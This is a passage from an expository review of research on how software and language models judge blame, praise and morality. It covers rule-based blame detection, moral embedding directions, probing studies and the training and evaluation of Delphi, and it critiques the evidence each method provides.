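The test data came from ISEAR, a survey from the 1990s in which psychologists asked nearly 3,000 people from different cultures about times when they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. Two annotators labelled its 7,660 comments, with a kappa of about 0.64. Orizu and He compared their rules with a trained support vector machine (SVM). The table gives the F-scores.

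| Label | Rules | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Praise | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Others | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Self-blame | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Blame of others | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Self-praise | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Praise of others | 0.51 | 0.16 |

Neither method's F-score for blame is much better than the 0.74 a program would get by labelling every comment as blame, because 58% of the comments in the test express blame. Across all three labels, the published recall figures imply that the rules classified about 68% of comments correctly and the SVM about 69%.

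The rules have a clearer advantage in identifying whom the writer blames or praises. Of about 263 comments that praised somebody else, the rules found roughly 139 and the SVM only about 32, even though the rules used no labelled examples. Orizu and He attribute this to the SVM's inability to distinguish types of pronoun. But they also removed "stopwords" before training it, and standard lists of these common words include "I", "he" and "she". If their list did too, the SVM was trained without the words that best distinguish self-praise from praise of others, and the comparison is weak evidence about the value of a theory of blame.

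The rules worked poorly on sentences without an object, such as "I lied", because the program detects an event by finding a verb and its object. Mistakes also accumulate, because later steps cannot correct a wrong subject from the parser or a wrong polarity from the lexicons.

### What foresight and coercion leave out

Orizu and He left out reasons because they wanted to know whether a comment expresses blame, not how much. But in the Path Model, a good enough reason can remove almost all the blame. "I told the burglar a lie" would probably count as self-blame under Orizu and He's rules, although few people would criticise the writer.

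They merged intention into foreseeability on the grounds that anyone who does something intentionally also foresees it. This is reasonable, but people can also foresee effects they don't intend. A dentist foresees that an injection will hurt but doesn't give it in order to hurt anyone. Without intention, the program also can't choose between examining reasons and examining obligation, and that choice is the central feature of the Path Model.

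The verb classes are only a rough guide, even to foresight. WordNet's possession verbs include "lose", so "I lost my sister's ring" would count as something the writer foresaw. WordNet puts verbs of hitting in its class for physical contact, which is not among the six that Orizu and He name.

Replacing obligation with coercion loses a different kind of information. Orizu and He describe obligation as the extent to which someone was able to prevent the event, but Malle and colleagues call that capacity. Obligation concerns whether it was the person's job to prevent it. A lifeguard and a tourist who watch a swimmer drown may both be acting freely, but the lifeguard has a much stronger duty to help. The paper also does not report a test without foreseeability and coercion, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the results, which may come mostly from polarity and pronouns.

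### Why praise is harder to detect

Praise made up only 13% of the test comments. Joy was the only clearly pleasant emotion among the seven in the survey, so the data contained far more material for blame. F-scores tend to be lower for rare labels. A program that always answered "praise" would score 0.23, so the rules' 0.52 for praise is a larger improvement on guessing than their 0.75 for blame.

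Human annotators also found praise harder to recognise than blame. When one annotator's labels are scored against the other's, the F-score is 0.87 for blame but only 0.60 for praise, a difference that the overall kappa does not show. The rules scored 0.52 on praise, not far below the annotators' 0.60. However, the program had an easier task, because its test included only comments on which both annotators agreed.

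People also assign praise differently from blame. Guglielmo and Malle (2019), in *Asymmetric morality*, cite experiments in which people strongly blamed someone who knowingly allowed a bad side effect but hardly praised someone who knowingly allowed a good one. If a factory owner expects a new road to shorten his neighbours' journeys but builds it only for his lorries, the neighbours have little reason to thank him. Foreseeability is therefore a particularly poor substitute for intention when the outcome is good, yet Orizu and He use the same rules for good and bad outcomes.

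In one of their experiments, Guglielmo and Malle asked 182 students to rate people who had thought about an action, intended it or carried it out. The students blamed people more for intending a bad action than for only thinking about it (3.75 against 3.45, where 5 meant "a lot of blame"), but praised them about equally for intending a good action and thinking about it (2.79 against 2.81). More recent experiments also suggest that intention matters less for praise than for blame. In *Which Matters More*, Li, Xiao and Sun (2025) asked 623 people about harmful acts and 628 about helpful ones. Blame depended mainly on intention (a standardised effect of 0.70, against 0.26 for the outcome), whereas praise depended more on the outcome.

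These findings support different conclusions. If outcomes largely determine praise, software could sensibly start by checking for a positive event, but that check would still give the factory owner too much credit. Detecting praise probably requires its own model, and psychologists have not yet developed one as detailed as the Path Model.

### Judging competence and judging character

People criticise each other for many things besides wrongdoing, such as being clumsy or old-fashioned. A competition run by the Australasian Language Technology Association (ALTA) asked university students to build programs that separate these kinds of judgement. ALTA's *2020 Shared Task Description* (2020) takes five categories from the linguists Martin and White. Normality (how unusual someone is), capacity (how capable) and tenacity (how determined) concern social esteem. Veracity (how honest) and propriety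 (how ethical) concern social sanction, which means praise or condemnation. "Capacity" here means general ability rather than the ability to prevent a particular event.

The distinction is useful because a program that relies on polarity would treat "he can't cook" and "he can't be trusted" alike. However, the categories do not record whether a judgement is favourable, so a program could correctly label a tweet "propriety" without identifying whether it praises or condemns someone.

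*Overview of the 2020 ALTA Shared Task* (Mollá, 2020) reports poor results for the three teams that submitted them, with average F-scores of 0.155, 0.105 and 0.053. There were only 200 tweets for training and 100 for testing. The scoring method also gave zero for any tweet that contained no judgement, even if the program correctly returned no label. This applied to 60% of the test tweets, so a perfect program would have scored 0.4.

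*Automatically Predicting Judgement Dimensions of Human Behaviour* (Aroyehun and Gelbukh, 2020) describes the winning entry, a language model trained further on the tweets. Aroyehun and Gelbukh made it return a label whenever it gave that label a probability of at least 10%, or 20% for "capacity", which raised its score on the final test data from 0.067 to 0.155. A simpler method based on short word sequences scored 0.16 on one part of the test data and zero on the other. Only 1.5% of the training tweets, or about three, were labelled "veracity". Aroyehun and Gelbukh conclude that the test was too small to show which model was better. It is even weaker evidence about whether the categories are learnable.

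### Grammar and blame in personal stories

"I hit him" and "he was hit" can describe the same event, but the passive leaves out who did it. Laboratory studies suggest that such wording affects blame. *The Impact of the #MeToo Movement on Language at Court* (2022) describes an experiment in which people read fictional reports of rape. When the victim was the grammatical subject of most sentences, readers were more likely to hold the victim partly responsible.

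Zhou, Smith and Lee (2021), in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, looked for this effect in 22,795 posts from r/AmItheAsshole. They expected writers whom the forum blamed to use more passives about themselves, as in "I was asked to be a bridesmaid". Instead, the writer was the subject of 45.8% of the passives in posts where the forum cleared them and 37.4% in posts where it blamed them.

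This does not refute the laboratory studies, because they varied the wording and kept the event the same, while the forum posts describe different events. Someone who writes "I was removed from the bridal party" may be using the passive because other people did something to them. Zhou and colleagues also point out that writers who feel guilty may describe a conflict differently, or choose their pronouns to look innocent. Separating these explanations requires rewriting the same story in several ways.

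Zhou and colleagues also used a tool that identifies the agent of each verb (who acts) and its patient (who or what the action affects). The writer made up 50.2% of agents in posts where the forum blamed them and 48.2% in the others. The writer was the patient 23.2% of the time in the first group and 23.8% in the second. These differences are statistically significant because there are so many posts, but they are too small to help much in judging an individual story. A classifier that used only post length had an F-score of 0.55. Adding seven features about agents, patients and verbs raised it to 0.56, and the passive features did not help.

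*The blame game* (2023) reports much larger effects on forum verdicts. Describing the writer as an agent was associated with 1.93 times the odds of blame (p = 0.05), and describing the writer as a patient with 0.53 times the odds (p = 0.03). Both estimates are only marginally significant. Negative sentiment had an even stronger association, at 3.18 times the odds. The problem with polarity applies here too, since a sad story and a shameful one can use equally negative words.

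### Bringing back intention and obligation

Newer datasets record the people in an event more explicitly. *MOKA* (2023) sets out a format for news reports that identifies who performed a moral action, whom it affected and whether it happened, which matters because newspapers often report threats and allegations. In *EMONA* (2024), annotators consider the agent's intention and the effect on the patient before they give an event a moral label. They needed several rounds of discussion to reach stable agreement. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (2026) tests whether language models can infer hidden intentions from descriptions of behaviour.

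*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct successor to Orizu and He's work, a benchmark that describes each person by five factors: intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, controllability and obligation. In one scenario, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader knowingly chooses the one with workers inside, and a soldier who also knows about the workers carries out the order. The task is to rate each person's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high.

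Two psychologists answered the questions independently and agreed on 86.8% of them. Yu and colleagues gave the 7,639 questions they agreed on to 32 language models. On blame, the best model, Grok-4.3, matched the psychologists 60.03% of the time. Always giving the most common answer for each type of story would score about 34%. The test used smaller models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, not the strongest available in late 2026, so 60% is not the limit for current systems. Grok-4.3 also ranked the people in a story by blame better than the 60% suggests, with a rank correlation of 0.70.

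Yu and colleagues also wrote a rule that calculates blame from the five factors. Even when given the correct yes-or-no value for each factor, the rule matched only 46.91% of the answers. Better tools for finding foresight or coercion in a text would therefore not have been enough to fix a system like Orizu and He's. Yes-or-no values may be too crude for a four-level answer, or the rule may combine them badly. Telling language models to consider the five factors raised average accuracy across both tasks only from 40.5% to 41.9%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 43.1%.

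To see whether models use these factors without being told to, Yu and colleagues examined the internal numbers of five small language models. A simple classifier could usually tell from these numbers whether a factor was present in a story. It did best on intention and obligation, reaching nearly 90% accuracy in the larger models, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then changed the numbers to strengthen or weaken one factor at a time. At two of the five depths they tested, changing intention or obligation moved the verdict in the expected direction for significantly more than half of the questions in every model. "Intention" here means acting deliberately, which is weaker than meaning to cause harm, but the two factors with the most consistent influence are still ones that Orizu and He had replaced. All of the stories have bad outcomes, so nobody yet knows whether the same factors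 affect how these models give praise.

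## Reading moral associations from word and sentence embeddings

A program that relies on word lists cannot score a phrase that contains none of the listed words. Embeddings avoid this problem because software can compute one for any phrase, without anyone having to list an action's consequences or label the action right or wrong. It is harder to show that the resulting score reflects a moral judgement.

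### A question and two answers

In *The Moral Choice Machine*, Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues (2019) put an action into a question, such as "Should I kill people?". The Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network trained on text from sources such as Wikipedia, news pages and forums, converts the question and the answers "Yes, I should" and "No, I should not" into embeddings. If the question's embedding is closer to that of the "no" answer, the action counts as a "Don't".

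The program measures closeness by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and ignores their length:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

To get x · y, multiply the first number in x by the first in y, do the same for the other positions, and add up the results. The length |x| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in x. The cosine is 1 if the embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The moral score, which the researchers call a bias, is

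bias(q, a, b) = cos(a, q) − cos(b, q)

where q is the question, a is the positive answer and b is the negative one.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with the question at (3, 4), "yes" at (5, 0) and "no" at (4, 3). All three have a length of 5. The question's cosine with "yes" is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / 25 = 0.60, and its cosine with "no" is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96. The score is 0.60 − 0.96 = −0.36, which is negative, so the method classifies killing people as a Don't.

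The real embeddings have 512 numbers, and the program combines the scores from ten questions, including "Is it allowed to…?", "Is it recommended to…?" and "Is it polite to…?". Combining them makes the score depend less on any one wording, but also mixes permission, advice and manners. The differences are small. The published score for "murder" is −0.515, but this appears to be the sum of the ten questions' scores, because *BERT has a Moral Compass* lists the same result as about −0.05.

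### Checking the ranking of verbs

Jentzsch and colleagues tested the method on verbs they had scored using a separate set of word embeddings, trained on Google News. They scored about 20,000 verbs by how much closer each one was to a list of positive words than to a list of negative words. The 50 highest-scoring verbs became the "Dos", such as "smile", "thank" and "picnic", and the 50 lowest-scoring became the "Don'ts", such as "murder", "slander" and "rot".

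Across these 100 verbs, the word scores and the question scores had a correlation (r) of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. When *BERT has a Moral Compass* repeated the test with Sentence-BERT, a newer encoder based on the language model BERT, the correlation rose to 0.88.

This is weak evidence about morality, because no person rated the verbs. The positive words include "rainbow", "diploma" and "vacation", and the negative ones include "cancer", "poverty" and "accident", so the test mostly shows that two sets of embeddings have similar associations with pleasantness. Jentzsch and colleagues also checked their verbs against a sentiment lexicon and found agreement, as one would expect if the verbs differ in pleasantness. Choosing only the most extreme verbs probably raised the correlation.

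The individual scores support this reading. "Rot", at −0.551, scored worse than "murder". The average score for the Dos was −0.007, so zero is not a usable boundary between good and bad. The two groups separated at about −0.2.

### What added context changes

Jentzsch and colleagues tested longer phrases only by ranking a few answers to questions. For "What is good behaviour?", the cosine was 0.29 for "Love your parents" and 0.10 for "Rob a bank". For "What to put in the toaster?", it was 0.62 for "bread" and 0.39 for "my hamster". Both rankings are sensible, but "my hamster" scored higher than "Love your parents", so cosines can't be compared across questions.

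Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2020) extended the study in *The Moral Choice Machine* and found that "kill time" had a positive score and "kill people" a negative one. When they retrained the encoder on old books, news, religious texts and the constitutions of 193 countries, the scores changed with the source. It is difficult to know how much of this variation reflects moral change, since words also change their meanings over five centuries.

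Embeddings that take context into account could still produce odd results. *BERT has a Moral Compass* reports that the original encoder scored "pursue the truth" at −0.048, almost the same as "kill people" at −0.047. With Sentence-BERT, the ten lowest-scoring phrases included "waste time" and "blame the media" but not "kill people".

### The moral direction

The next method dropped the answers. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for a single direction in Sentence-BERT's embeddings that runs from bad actions to good ones. They put 64 verbs, such as "murder", "thank" and "travel", into the ten questions and averaged the embeddings for each verb. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points differs most. The score of a new phrase is its position along that direction:

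score(u, m) = u · m

where u is the phrase's embedding and m is the direction, with a length of 1. Dividing by the largest score, that of "killing people", puts the results between −1 and 1.

This direction accounted for 25.6% of the variation among the verbs. The next two directions barely correlated with people's ratings, which suggests that the moral information was concentrated in the first.

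The method uses no moral labels in the usual sense, but the choice of verbs supplies some of the same information. Most of the verbs came from the earlier Dos and Don'ts. When Schramowski and colleagues used three random sets of common verbs instead, the correlation with people's ratings fell from 0.78 to 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. A different set of Dos and Don'ts produced scores that correlated at 0.92 with the original ones. The direction is therefore stable as long as someone first picks verbs that are clearly good or bad.

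The ratings came from 29 people in Darmstadt and 234 crowdworkers in ten countries, who answered "yes" or "no" to 117 questions such as "Should I steal money?". A human score of 1 means that everyone said yes, and −1 that everyone said no. The model's scores correlated at 0.78 with the Darmstadt group's scores and at 0.79 with the crowdworkers' scores. The table shows some of the results.

| Action | Moral direction | Darmstadt | Crowdworkers |
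|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Harming people | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

The method handles "killing time" well, but it puts eating meat close to eating humans and gives helping old people a nearly neutral score. The correlation across all the questions can be high despite such errors, because many of the actions are obviously good or bad.

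The human scores also have problems. A score of −0.6 for "harming people" means that about 20% of the crowdworkers said yes to "Should I harm people?", even though the researchers had removed participants who failed control questions. Some of the remaining participants were probably careless or misread the question. "Should" is also ambiguous, as Talat and colleagues pointed out about Delphi. Every participant in Darmstadt thought that one should have savings, but this is financial advice, which few people would call a moral duty.

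A harder test used 966 pairs of sentences that differ in a detail, such as shooting at a paper target or at a person. The moral direction identified the better action in 84% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Schramowski and colleagues also used the direction to filter the output of GPT-2, an early text generator, by blocking words that would make a sentence's score negative. The share of prompts that led to at least one highly toxic continuation fell from 9.8% to 1.2%, according to an automatic toxicity detector.

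### Sentence embeddings compared with simpler features

Sentence embeddings could be useful simply because they record which words appear. Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020) tested this in *Contextualized moral inference* by comparing the embeddings with simpler features on three sets of vignettes (short descriptions of behaviour) from moral psychology.

The Chadwick set has 500 behaviours in ten categories, one each for the presence and the absence of honesty, loyalty, friendliness, charitableness and cooperativeness. The Clifford set has 132 written violations, and the McCurrie set has 69 descriptions of video clips. Both use five categories from moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgement draws on a few basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Every item in these two sets is a violation, so the task is to identify what kind of wrong it is.

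Xie and colleagues trained four standard classifiers on each type of feature and tested them on vignettes left out of training. The table shows the accuracy of logistic regression, which did best in most cases.

| Feature | Chadwick (500) | Clifford (132) | McCurrie (69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence embedding (Sentence-BERT) | 51.8% | 65.8% | 49.2% |
| Word embedding of the main verb | 34.3% | 58.6% | 47.6% |
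| Average of all word embeddings | 13.2% | 32.3% | 38.0% |
| Distance from lists of moral words | 8.4% | 32.3% | 38.0% |
| Emotion ratings of the words | 8.0% | 23.3% | 38.0% |

Sentence embeddings did best on all three sets, with a large lead on Chadwick. On McCurrie, they beat the main verb by about one vignette. Three of the classifiers scored exactly 38.0% on McCurrie, which suggests that they simply chose the most common category. Xie and colleagues give 10% as the chance level for every set, but guessing among five equal categories would be right 20% of the time, so the emotion ratings did little better than chance on Clifford.

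The emotion features are ratings of each word's pleasantness, intensity and sense of control, averaged over the vignette. Knowing only whether a Chadwick behaviour was good or bad, a program could guess the trait correctly 20% of the time. None of the four classifiers reached 13% with the emotion features, so the averages seem to have lost even the difference between good and bad behaviour. Using the verb alone worked much better than averaging all the words, probably because words such as "the" and "team" dilute the average.

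Unlike the moral direction, the classifiers learned from labelled vignettes. Their results therefore show that sentence embeddings contain information about moral categories, and that a few hundred examples are enough to extract some of it.

### Measuring how bad an action is

Speeding and killing a child are both wrong, but killing a child is much worse. Zhao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *From Polarity to Intensity*, built MoralScore to measure such differences. It takes an action and its consequence as input, and it can be trained with only "moral" or "immoral" labels, which are easier to collect than exact ratings.

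MoralScore first builds scales from word embeddings, such as "thoughtful" to "thoughtless", by subtracting the average embedding of a word's antonyms from that of its synonyms. It keeps the nine scales that best separate moral from immoral texts and adds up a text's positions on them to get a first score. It then sorts the training texts into seven groups by this score and compares the new text with ten from each group, with priority given to texts on similar subjects. One version measures each difference along the moral direction, and another uses a language model to judge which text is more ethical. Finally, MoralScore combines the results for the action and the consequence.

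For the test, five people ranked 100 texts, and Zhao and colleagues kept the three most similar rankings. They measured the average difference between a text's position in the program's ranking and its position in a person's.

| Ranking | Average difference in places |
|---|---|
| People compared with each other | 12.12 |
| MoralScore, moral direction version | 17.41 |
| MoralScore, language model version | 18.47 |
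| Moral word lexicon | 30.76 |
| Moral Choice Machine | 38.01 |

A random order of 100 texts would misplace each text by 33.3 places on average, so the Moral Choice Machine did worse than chance. This suggests that the method transfers badly, but it is not a fair test of the original method, because Zhao and colleagues used only one question, "Is it ok if…?", and inputs much longer than the verbs it was designed for.

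MoralScore is clearly better overall, but the evidence that it measures intensity is weak. Its first version was out by 16.35 places when ranking only the moral texts and by 14.41 when ranking only the immoral ones. If about half of the 100 texts were moral, as in the full dataset, a random order within each half would be out by roughly 17. Most of its success therefore seems to come from separating moral texts from immoral ones. The second version was out by only 12.94 places on immoral texts, but it was no better than chance on moral ones. People also agreed less about moral texts, which fits the earlier finding that praise is harder to label than blame.

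Many of MoralScore's worst errors involved combinations of actions. For example, it is harmless to surprise a brother with a visit or to stay somewhere for a month, but a surprise visit that lasts a month is an imposition.

### When words keep bad company

All of these methods rely on words used in similar contexts having similar embeddings. If "steal" often appears near "criminal", its embedding will reflect that. But a word can often appear in texts about wrongdoing without describing wrongdoing itself. Jentzsch and colleagues give this as the reason "exculpate", which means to clear someone of blame, was among the 50 Don'ts. An early version of the moral direction rated travelling to Germany as bad and travelling to the United States as good, which *BERT has a Moral Compass* tentatively attributes to historical material in Wikipedia.

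Negation is a persistent problem, because "not" reverses a sentence's meaning but leaves most of its words unchanged. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the classifier labelled refusing to serve a badly dressed customer as "charitable". Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2023), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, had to remove "not" and "never" from a moral questionnaire and reverse the scores before using it.

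Common phrases can also distort a model's scores. Hämmerl and colleagues compared moral scores for film subtitles in different languages. An English model gave "Traitors ... like you!" a positive score, probably because "like you" is usually friendly, while the German equivalent scored negative. A multilingual model gave "They're dying to meet you" a negative score. It also gave a positive score to the German phrase *Pures Gift* ("pure poison"), apparently because *Gift* looks like the English word. The researchers examined the sentence pairs with the largest disagreements, so these examples don't show how often such errors occur.

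Rare actions have the opposite problem, because there is little text to learn from. The verb with the most negative Sentence-BERT score (−0.300) was "disarticulate", a surgical term for separating bones at a joint. "Miscount" was also among the ten lowest, but "murder" was not. BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces, so prefixes such as "dis-" and "mis-" may have affected these scores.

Learning from the contexts that words share is usually not enough for a model to capture moral judgements of even simple actions. When Hämmerl and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the words in each sentence, the moral direction from an English BERT model had a correlation of −0.13 with people's ratings. The correlation rose to 0.86 after further training on pairs of sentences labelled for whether one implies or contradicts the other. A few models did fairly well without this step, including a Chinese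 one with a correlation of 0.70. The labels are not about morality, but learning to recognise contradictions probably helps a model separate sentences that have similar words and opposite meanings.

### What newer studies find inside language models

Recent studies examine the numbers a language model computes as it processes text, usually with a probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers. Their results support the claim that moral information is easy to extract from them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the moral foundations correspond to clearly separable directions, in a pattern that resembles human labels.

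Evidence from language models suggests that one moral direction is too few. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on small models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each probe learned to distinguish sentences about one of six moral foundations, including liberty, from matched neutral sentences. If there were only one moral direction, all six probes would have found it, and the cosines between their directions would be close to 1. The cosines averaged 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six unrelated concepts such as tense and topic, so the moral directions are distinct but have something in common.

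A single score is especially limited for dilemmas. One test case is about a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain, which sets care against authority. Reblitz-Richardson found that the directions for a dilemma's two foundations explained only about 12% of the dilemma's own direction, compared with 4% for unrelated foundations. So most of what distinguishes a dilemma from neutral text is not a mixture of its two foundations.

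Information can be readable from a model without the model using it. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the ethical framework behind each step of a model's reasoning. In both models tested, the layer where a probe could best read the framework differed from the layer with the largest estimated reduction in drift. Yu and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence of use, since changing the numbers for intention or obligation changed the verdict.

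The oldest doubt about these methods, that they may detect emotion rather than morality, is unresolved. Reblitz-Richardson's probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones, but moral sentences also tend to be more emotional, so what the six directions share could be emotion. Testing this would require pairs of sentences, one emotional but not moral and the other neutral. Reblitz-Richardson proposes such a test but has not run it.

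## Training a model on crowdworkers' judgements

Supervised training gives a model moral information directly, whereas the methods in the previous section look for what a model picked up while learning to process text. Researchers collect descriptions of actions, pay people to judge them, and train a model to reproduce the judgements. This takes far more human work than searching blogs, but the program no longer has to infer approval or disapproval from words like "relieved" or "arrested".

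Delphi is the largest system of this kind. Its developers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle trained it on existing datasets, so how it classifies actions as good or bad depends on what the makers of those datasets asked their crowdworkers to do.

### Where the situations and labels come from

Most of the data comes from Social Chemistry 101, a 2020 dataset. Its situations come from the Reddit forums r/AmItheAsshole and r/confessions, the American advice column Dear Abby, and ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories that crowdworkers invented. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, a 2026 study that uses the dataset, points out that the Dear Abby part contains only the columns' titles and that the crowdworkers did not write the ROCStories with moral questions in mind.

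A crowdworker reads a situation and writes "rules of thumb" that it brings to mind. Each rule combines a judgement, such as "it's rude", with an action, such as "running the blender at 5am". Each rule also has labels for 12 attributes, including whether the action is legal and whether it is good, bad or a matter for the individual. These labels apply to the general rule and do not record who was at fault in the original story. Jiang and colleagues report that the dataset contains 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations.

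One attribute is an estimate of how many people would agree with the rule, on a scale that starts at "almost no one". Delphi's developers list the action, the situation and the judgement among the fields they used for training, but not this estimate. A rule that hardly anyone accepts could therefore count as much in training as one that nearly everyone accepts.

ETHICS, another dataset from 2020, has five parts, but Delphi's training data uses only one, "commonsense morality". *Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports that this part has 13,910 training examples and 3,885 test examples. Some are scenarios of one or two sentences written by crowdworkers, and others are Reddit posts of up to six paragraphs. ETHICS excludes divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment by design, so a high score shows that a model can recognise clear cases.

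Moral Stories (2021) provides more context. Each story has seven sentences: a norm, a situation, an intention, a moral and an immoral way of carrying out the intention, and a consequence of each. In one story, Mike has failed a big test and wants to release his frustration physically, so he goes to a boxing gym and hits heavy bags. The immoral version has to start from the same situation and intention, so a model can't find the right label just by recognising the subject.

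Social Bias Frames (2020) consists of social media posts with labels for offensive or sexual content. Delphi's developers turned each post into an action by adding a word such as "saying" or "posting". They included the dataset to counter prejudice, for example by teaching the model that "saying we shouldn't lower our standards to hire women" is bad.

### From labels to questions and answers

Jiang and colleagues merged these datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank. They also added a small set of paired actions from a fifth dataset, Scruples, but Delphi is not intended for comparing actions.

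| Source | Examples in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101: actions | 971,620 |
| Social Chemistry 101: statements to accept or reject | 477,514 |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 |
| ETHICS: short commonsense scenarios | 20,948 |
| Scruples: pairs of actions | 28,296 |
| Total | 1,670,620 |

Social Chemistry 101 supplies 87% of the total, so the Norm Bank is mostly a collection of rules of thumb.

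Software put every example into question-and-answer form. It also turned the action "change plans if there's a good reason" into the question "Can I change plans if there's a good reason?", and both versions have the answer "it's okay". Other versions add the situation. Software created false statements by reversing the judgement in a rule. For example, "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" has the answer "yes, it's ok", while "It's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" has the answer "no, it's ok". The developers also varied grammar and punctuation so that "eating pizza" and "ate pizza" would get the same answer.

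The 1.7 million examples represent far fewer human judgements. For example, an action from Moral Stories can appear in six forms: alone, with the situation, or with the situation and the intention, each as a statement and as a question. If every action appears in all six, the 144,000 Moral Stories examples come from 24,000 actions.

The conversion also blurred the difference between acceptable and good actions. The commonsense part of ETHICS only separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, but the Norm Bank's answer to "I used the food with permission" is "it's good". Mike's trip to the boxing gym is also classed as "good", although the accompanying text is only "it's fine". A model trained on these answers will learn to call some actions good when they are merely acceptable.

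### How Delphi learned

Delphi is based on T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output). A team that included some of Delphi's developers had already trained T5 on six sets of questions about everyday life and the physical world, and called the result Unicorn. Delphi's developers started from Unicorn because many moral judgements depend on knowledge of these subjects. For example, asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin is wrong because the child could get a shock.

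They then trained Unicorn on the Norm Bank. Suppose the model gives the answer "it's rude" a probability of 5% for "running the blender at 5am". The training program changes the parameters slightly to make this answer more likely, then moves on to other examples. After enough steps, the model also tends to give suitable answers for actions it has not seen, such as drilling at dawn. Delphi's training took 400,000 steps of 16 examples each. Given a description of an action, Delphi outputs one of three classes (good, bad, or discretionary, which means the decision is up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude".

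The extra training in common sense made little difference. When Jiang and colleagues started from the original T5 instead, two-class accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. The amount of moral data mattered more. A smaller T5 reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of the training data, or about 1,400 examples, and 93.2% with the complete set. This suggests that T5 already contained much of the relevant knowledge and that the first examples mainly taught it how to answer.

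Variety in the training examples also improved accuracy. A model trained on 1% of the data, with simple and detailed actions mixed together, was 89.7% accurate, while a model trained on seven times as many examples, all of them simple, was 87.1% accurate.

### The 92.8% and what it counts

Delphi agreed with crowdworkers on 92.8% of examples held out from training, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. The version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 also reports 60.2% to 82.8% for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The table shows results for described actions from the earlier version of the paper, which gives a more detailed breakdown.

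| System | Correct, three classes | Correct, two classes | Phrases that crowdworkers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4% | 93.5% | 91.2% |
| GPT-3 with 30 examples | 49.9% | 68.9% | 83.9% |
| GPT-3 with 3 examples | 50.0% | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| GPT-3 with no examples | 41.7% | 52.3% | not tested |
| Always the most common class | 40.6% | 66.1% | not applicable |

The 92.8% is the average of 91.2%, the figure in the last column, and 94.3%, the equivalent for statements to accept or reject. For both figures, three crowdworkers rated whether each of Delphi's phrases was plausible, with the majority deciding. This standard is easier to meet than an exact match, since "it's rude" and "it's inconsiderate" could both be plausible answers to the same question.

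Delphi was right 80.4% of the time on the three classes. The two-class score is higher because it combines "good" with "discretionary", on the grounds that the boundary between them is often unclear. That is reasonable for a program that only has to detect wrongdoing, but a program that recognises praiseworthy actions has to distinguish good actions from merely permitted ones, which the two-class score does not measure.

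GPT-3's 60.2% is an average of two-class scores, so it isn't directly comparable with Delphi's 92.8%. On described actions, GPT-3 without examples did worse than a program that always gave the most common answer. But its overall score rose to 82.8% when the researchers put 30 examples in its instructions, without changing its parameters. Thirty examples can't contain much moral knowledge, so GPT-3 probably had a good deal of it already and needed to be shown the format. This casts doubt on Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary training teaches a model very little about morality.

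GPT-4's score of 79.5% has the same limitation, because GPT-4 also answered without examples. The older GPT-3 scored higher when given 30 examples, and it would be odd if it understood everyday morality better than GPT-4. The comparison with Delphi mainly shows that 1.4 million training examples helped Delphi predict the Norm Bank's particular labels.

### Adding context to an action

Details can reverse a moral judgement, and Delphi often handled them well. It labelled "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. It labelled mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but not "if you live in the middle of nowhere".

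Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 259 situations, which they wrote by starting with simple actions and adding or changing details. Delphi was correct on 88.7% of them, while GPT-3 was correct on 75.4% when given three examples and 72.6% when given 30. The published advantage of 16.1 points uses the lower GPT-3 score, and the advantage over the higher score is 13.3 points. They also found that an added detail always moved Delphi's judgement in the same direction as people's, although the size of the change matched in only 74.5% of cases.

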